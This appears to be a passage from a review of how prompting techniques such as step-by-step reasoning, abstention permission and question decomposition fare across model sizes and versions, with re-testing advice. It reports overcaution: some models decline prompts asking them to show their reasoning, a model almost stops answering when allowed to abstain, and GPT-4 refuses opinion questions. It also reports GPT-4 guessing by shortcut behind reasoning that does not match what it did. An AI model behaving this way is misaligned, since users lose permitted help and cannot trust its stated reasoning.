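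Khan and colleagues' multiple-choice results are too erratic to be good evidence about reasoning. With the phrase, Gemma 3 12B's score fell from 85.4% to 32.8% on one set of science questions, while Mistral Nemo's rose from 41.6% to 63.6%. On a set of algebra questions with five options, Gemma scored 21% without the phrase, about the same as guessing, even though it solved most of the GSM8K problems. The researchers' program generally took the first capital letter from A to E in a reply as the answer, so it may have misread replies that began with an explanation.

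On harder questions, step-by-step prompting can help little, whatever the model's size. *QuantumBench* (2025) tested it on quantum physics questions with ten models that had no reasoning training. Many improved, but generally not by much. The paper concludes that a simple prompt can't make up for a lack of basic ability in the subject.

### Abstention and size

The gains from allowing abstention don't depend on model size in a comparable way. Weak models often handle an instruction to abstain badly, some by abstaining too much and others by abstaining too little. Llama 3 8B almost stopped answering when given permission to say "I don't know", whereas GPT-3.5-turbo often failed to follow Hintsanen's instruction to abstain.

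Some models also abstain because of a question's format, and larger models may do this less. Ling and colleagues tested three models on true-or-false logic questions, and GPT-5.4-nano chose "Unknown" most often. It is presumably the smallest of the three, but the developers don't publish the sizes, and three models from three companies are weak evidence of a trend.

Medical questions seem to show the opposite pattern. In CLEAR, larger models had a wider gap between how often they chose the right answer when it was listed and how often they abstained when it wasn't. They aren't necessarily worse at abstaining, since their accuracy may improve faster with size than their ability to reject a list without the right answer. A model that picks at random from four options has no gap, because it chooses the right answer 25% of the time and "None of the Above" 25% of the time. A model can also have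 a large gap and still abstain relatively well, as GPT-5.2 did.

A model must also be able to judge whether its answer is right, and early evidence suggested that this ability required a large model too. In results that Wei and colleagues collected in 2022, asking a model whether its own answer was true worked better than more standard measures of confidence only in the largest model tested, which had 52 billion parameters. But Moon later got useful results from the same method with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

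Differences between developers are larger than any of these trends. On AA-Omniscience, the tiny LFM3-1.7B and two of Google's most capable models all have low hallucination rates, while Claude Fable 5.2's is much higher. Nguyen and colleagues also found wide variation among small models. A model's size is therefore a poor predictor of how it will respond to permission to say "I don't know".

### The three techniques compared

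Madhwal and colleagues found that question decomposition helped weaker models most. Earlier evidence had suggested that this technique, too, was only for large models, because least-to-most prompting first worked at 175 billion parameters. The results may differ because least-to-most prompting requires the model to split the question itself, whereas Madhwal and colleagues supplied sub-questions that people had checked.

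The table's last two rows use their results on Bamboogle. "Small" means up to about 14 billion parameters, and "large" means open models of about 30 to 70 billion, unless the cell names another.

| Technique | Small models | Large models | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt | No gain on GSM8K in 2022; now large gains over direct answers, but almost none over a plain question | Tripled PaLM 62B's GSM8K score in 2022, with worked examples | Little to gain, because most already reason unasked |
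| Permission to say "I don't know" | Unpredictable; Llama 3 8B stopped answering | Little evidence | Far fewer errors when a question contains a false detail; less evidence for answers from memory |
| Ready-made sub-questions | 21 to 27 points more accurate | 26 to 27 points more accurate | 2 to 3 points more accurate |
| Abstaining when two answers disagree | Qwen3 8B answers only 18% of questions | Llama 3.3 70B answers about 48% | GPT-5.1 answers 89%, and its false-answer rate falls from 15% to 6% |

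## Do the gains survive a change of model version?

The gains often don't survive a change of model version. A prompt that raises accuracy on one version may do nothing on the next, and another prompt may start to work only after an update. Step-by-step prompts have lost much of their value because developers now build the reasoning into the model. There is less evidence on permission to say "I don't know" and on question decomposition, because researchers have seldom tested exactly the same prompt on successive versions.

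### The same prompts three months apart

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave identical prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. One task was to judge whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime (half were). The other was to count the "happy" numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1.

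The table shows accuracy without and then with a request to think step by step.

| Task and model | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers, GPT-4 | 59.6% → 84.0% | 51.0% → 51.1% |
| Prime numbers, GPT-3.5 | 50.5% → 49.6% | 60.4% → 76.2% |
| Happy numbers, GPT-4 | 27.0% → 83.6% | 32.0% → 35.2% |
| Happy numbers, GPT-3.5 | 32.2% → 30.6% | 27.6% → 48.2% |

GPT-4's gain vanished because the June version did not follow the instruction to reason step by step. Its average reply to the prime-number questions shrank from 638 characters to 4, the length of "[No]". GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. In March it tended to write "No" first and reason afterwards, so even correct reasoning came too late to affect the answer, but in June it reasoned first.

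### The trouble with a test made of primes

The first version of the study tested the models on 500 prime numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in the March version to 2.4% in the June version. The press covered the drop in articles such as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that a model could get every question right by always answering "prime". They added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They judged all four model versions equally bad at the task.

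Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites of their own, which produced the figures in the table. The 84% accuracy doesn't rule out the claim that GPT-4 was guessing, because the two sets of composites were very different. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30, so that no shortcut would work. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. A model that called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84% on this test.

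GPT-4 may not have worked this way, but its written steps don't rule it out. It listed the right divisors to try, but often showed no division before declaring that none of them worked. In one reply it wrote that 4323 is not divisible by 3, though 3 × 1441 = 4323. So the 24-point gain in March may come mostly from one easy check. The happy-number result is harder to explain this way, because the answer is a count and no single digit reveals it.

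Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a model's capabilities from its behavior. They say capabilities come from pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat, while regular fine-tuning changes how the model responds to a given prompt. The June version of GPT-4 could presumably still reason in steps but no longer did so when asked. The distinction is less clear now because training after pretraining can greatly improve reasoning, as it did for VibeThinker. A new version may differ in both capabilities and behavior, and a change in either can stop a prompt from working.

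### How the advice changed

By 2025, the usual reason for a small gain from step-by-step prompting was that models no longer needed to be asked for steps. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a Wharton School report, tested several models on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, asking each question 25 times. For models without reasoning training, asking for steps generally raised average accuracy a little. It also made answers more variable, so some models occasionally failed questions they otherwise got right. Models with reasoning training gained little or nothing and took 20% to 80% longer to reply.

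Model developers' guidance has changed in the same direction. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for models such as o3 and o4-mini, advises against chain-of-thought prompts because these models already reason internally. It says "think step by step" may not help and can sometimes hinder. For the later GPT-5.5, OpenAI advises against step-by-step instructions for a task "unless the exact path matters".

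Anthropic's advice changed more sharply. In 2025, its *Let Claude think (chain of thought prompting) to increase performance* said that giving Claude space to think "can dramatically improve" its results. As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* describes step-by-step prompts as a fallback for when thinking is off. It warns that several recent models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, may decline a prompt that asks them to write out their reasoning. Claude Fable 5 has a refusal category called "reasoning extraction", so the purpose is presumably to stop people from copying the reasoning. These models could therefore refuse an old chain-of-thought prompt that improved earlier models' answers.

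Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* suggests that anyone who used chain-of-thought prompts to make Gemini 2.5 reason should try a simpler prompt and the high thinking setting. It warns that Gemini 3 may over-analyse elaborate prompts written for older models. Google Cloud's *Thinking prompting guide* still suggests explicit steps, but only if a general instruction fails first.

None of these guides gives accuracy figures for its advice on step-by-step prompts, but three competitors agree, and their advice fits the Wharton results. It doesn't apply to every current model, because some still let developers turn reasoning off. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, but GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna have a setting without reasoning. A step-by-step request could still help in that setting. The Decoder's *OpenAI publishes prompting guide for GPT-5.1* reports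 that OpenAI said the same about GPT-5.1's non-reasoning mode.

The effect of asking a model to check its answer also depends on the version. Anthropic still recommends asking Claude to verify its answer before finishing, and considers this a reliable way to catch errors, especially in code and mathematics. But Claude Opus 5 already checks its own work, and the instruction can make it check too much, which adds tokens and delay, so Anthropic advises deleting it for that model. Anthropic doesn't report that the instruction lowers accuracy.

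### Why an update changes a prompt's effect

The gains from chain-of-thought prompting have shrunk since 2022, probably mostly because models now write out steps without being asked. This can't explain the change in GPT-4, which reasoned less after its 2023 update.

Training after pretraining also changes how a model interprets instructions. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer yes or no in square brackets, and compliance fell from 99.5% in March to 0.5% in June. The June version used the brackets but capitalised the first letter of the answer, which the researchers counted as a failure. Performance fell more on combined instructions than on single ones. GPT-4 followed "remove quotations" and "add a comma to each word" separately about as well in June as in March, but its performance on the two together dropped by 24 points.

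A model's willingness to answer can also change between versions, even when the prompt doesn't give it permission to abstain. In the same study, GPT-4 gave an opinion on 97.6% of survey questions in March but only 22.1% in June, when it often replied that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions. Those questions have no right answer, so the change isn't over-abstention. But it shows that a model's baseline willingness to answer can shift greatly, and a permission instruction adds to that baseline.

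An update can also make a cautionary instruction more effective. In Omar and colleagues' tests with invented clinical details, a caution reduced hallucinations much more for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra follows instructions better than its predecessors and is more likely to ask for clarification where they would have made an assumption. An "if unsure" instruction written for an older model might therefore make GPT-6 Astra abstain more often than the older model did.

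Some apparent gains and losses come from changes in format. In Chen and colleagues' programming test, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks that the testing program couldn't run. With the extra text removed, the June version scored 70%, so its code had improved. A program that used GPT-4 to search Wikipedia for answers to multi-hop questions rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, and the researchers suggest that this was partly because the program couldn't read some of the March version's correct answers.

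Formatting that looks irrelevant can have a large effect even on a single model. Sclar, Choi and colleagues varied details like separators and spacing in few-shot prompts without changing their meaning (*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, 2023). Accuracy differed by as much as 76 points on one task with Llama 2 13B. The formats that worked best for one model were only weakly related to those that worked best for another. Someone who picks the best of ten wordings on one version has therefore partly picked a format that happens to suit that version.

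Sometimes a new version doesn't accept the old method. Kojima and colleagues' prompt supplied the start of the model's answer, which developers call a prefill, and Claude models from version 4.6 on return an error if a request ends with a prefill. When GPT-6 models reason, developers can't set the temperature, so they can't use the low temperature that Chen and colleagues used to reduce randomness. They also can't obtain the token probabilities that Moon's outside threshold requires.

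### Training a model to abstain

A prompt's effect depends on how each new model version responds to it. Training can instead build abstention into the model, and the owner of an open-weight model can keep that version unchanged indefinitely. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, compared the two approaches on medical multiple-choice questions using two small models, IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B. The prompted models had "I don't know" as a fifth option. The trained models also learned from about 8,000 questions, with 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a fixed reward for abstaining.

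| Model and method | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | False-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite, no option | 46.8% | 53.2% | – | 53.2% |
| Granite, option in the prompt | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% | 52.0% |
| Granite, trained, reward −0.25 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% | 50.0% |
| Granite, trained, reward 0 | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% | 28.6% |
| Granite, trained, reward 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |
| Qwen3, no option | 67.5% | 32.5% | – | 32.5% |
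| Qwen3, option in the prompt | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3, trained, reward 0 | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3, trained, reward 0.3 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% | 17.7% |

Training with the highest reward cut Qwen3's wrong answers by two-thirds, far more than the prompt did, but it also lost far more right answers. Training avoided 22 wrong answers and lost 20 right ones, while the prompt avoided about five wrong answers for every two right ones it lost. If abstaining is worth nothing to the user, the two methods have almost the same net score, about 38 points per 100 questions. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

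Training made the models respond to the payoffs, which stating penalties in a prompt mostly fails to do. With these rewards, the correctness threshold is (1 + reward)/2, so it rises from 0.375 to 0.5 and then 0.65 across Granite's three rows. Granite gets about 47% of the questions right, so if it couldn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, its best policy would be to answer everything at the lowest threshold and nothing at the other two. It came close to that policy, abstaining on 7%, 78% and 100% of the questions.

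Rewards alone didn't teach Granite to abstain on open-ended mathematics problems. It almost never wrote "I don't know" before training, so there was almost nothing to reward, and it never abstained afterwards. Jha and colleagues addressed this by first training the model on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". It then abstained on 39% of the problems, but its share of right answers fell from 50% to 35%.

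A more flexible approach is to train the model only to answer well and leave the decision to abstain to a separate program. Zhang and colleagues tested this in October 2026 as an alternative to abstention training such as TruthRL. They split the false-answer rate r at coverage c into parts:

r = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

Here r₀ is the model's original error rate when it answers every question. G_ans is the net number of wrong answers that the method corrects, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of withheld answers that were originally wrong.

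Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a filter withholds 30 answers, of which 24 were wrong. Then c = 0.7 and G_dis = 0.8. The remaining 70 answers contain 16 errors, a false-answer rate of 23%. If training also corrected a net 3.5 of those answers, it would add a G_ans of 0.05 and lower the rate to 18%.

Zhang and colleagues trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for accuracy alone. They then fitted a small classifier to each model's internal activity to estimate how likely an answer was to be right, and withheld the lowest-scoring answers. At equal coverage (the share of questions answered), the false-answer rate was on average 1.5 points lower than with TruthRL, and 8 to 9 points lower than with two other kinds of abstention training. The advantage over TruthRL came entirely from the reasoning model, Qwen3 8B; on the other two models TruthRL did slightly better.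 But the classifier's cut-off could still be adjusted, unlike TruthRL's coverage.

In the same experiment, training for accuracy often made Llama 3.1 8B's own signs of doubt, such as token probabilities and disagreement between samples, worse at identifying its errors. The classifier held up much better because the researchers refitted it after the training, but few users of commercial models can fit such a classifier. A confidence cut-off chosen for one version of a model therefore needs to be recalibrated for the next.

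### How large a re-test has to be

The simplest re-test runs the same questions on the new version with and without the prompt. Suppose the error rate without the prompt is p₁ = 20%, and a fall to p₂ = 15% would be worth having. The number of questions needed in each condition is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false alarm when the prompt makes no difference. The 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The result is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 900 questions. Detecting a fall half as large, from 20% to 17.5%, would take about 3,800. A test with 100 questions, like the one by Jha and colleagues, can reliably detect only much larger effects.

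This formula assumes that each condition gets different questions. Using the same ones in both removes much of the noise, because some questions are simply harder than others. What matters then is d, the share of questions on which exactly one condition gives a wrong answer. With δ for the difference in error rates, here 0.05,

n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²))² ÷ δ²

| Questions on which only one condition is wrong | Questions needed |
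|---|---|
| 5% (the prompt corrects errors and causes none) | about 155 |
| 10% | about 310 |
| 20% | about 625 |
| 29% (the two sets of errors are unrelated) | about 910 |

d is probably between 10% and 20%. Turning on thinking changed 16% to 19% of the Qwen3 models' TriviaQA answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On a US medical licensing exam, 12.2% of GPT-4's answers changed between March and June 2023, although its accuracy fell by only about 4 points. About 600 questions, each asked both ways, would therefore be reasonable.

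Testing whether the gain has survived takes more work than testing whether the prompt helps now, because it means comparing results with and without the prompt on both versions. If the prompt used to lower the error rate from 20% to 15% and now does nothing, detecting the loss would take about 1,900 questions in each of the four conditions without pairing. The old version also has to be still available. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2023 that OpenAI kept old versions for only a few months, so it makes sense to save the old model's answers before it is withdrawn.

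Repeating each question helps separate the prompt's effect from random variation between runs. When Chen and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 twice on the same opinion survey, its answers differed between runs on 2.8% of the questions in March and 7.0% in June, even at a low temperature. But asking 100 questions nine times is not equivalent to asking 900 different questions, because it still covers only 100 facts.

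Abstention increases the number of questions needed. If the new version answers 70% of them, getting 900 answers takes nearly 1,300 questions. The two conditions will also produce answers to different questions, so the paired formula no longer applies to the false-answer rate. One solution is to give every question a score, such as 1 for right, −1 for wrong and 0 for "I don't know", and compare the paired scores. Another is to compare false-answer rates at the same coverage, by ranking the answers of the version that abstains less by confidence and dropping the lowest until the coverage matches.

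The correct answers to the questions should also vary, and include both "yes" and "no", to avoid the problem with the primes.

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and date | A general name such as "GPT-4" can refer to different models over time |
| Reasoning or effort setting, and temperature if adjustable | Defaults differ between versions, and some models always reason |
| Complete prompt, including the system prompt, examples and spacing | Small changes of format can move scores by many points |
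| Raw replies and the marking rule | Correct answers in an unexpected format can look like errors |
| Right answers, wrong answers and abstentions | These give coverage and the false-answer rate |
| Refusals and unreadable replies, counted separately | Neither shows that the model was unsure of a fact |
| Tokens and time per question | A prompt that no longer improves accuracy may still add cost |
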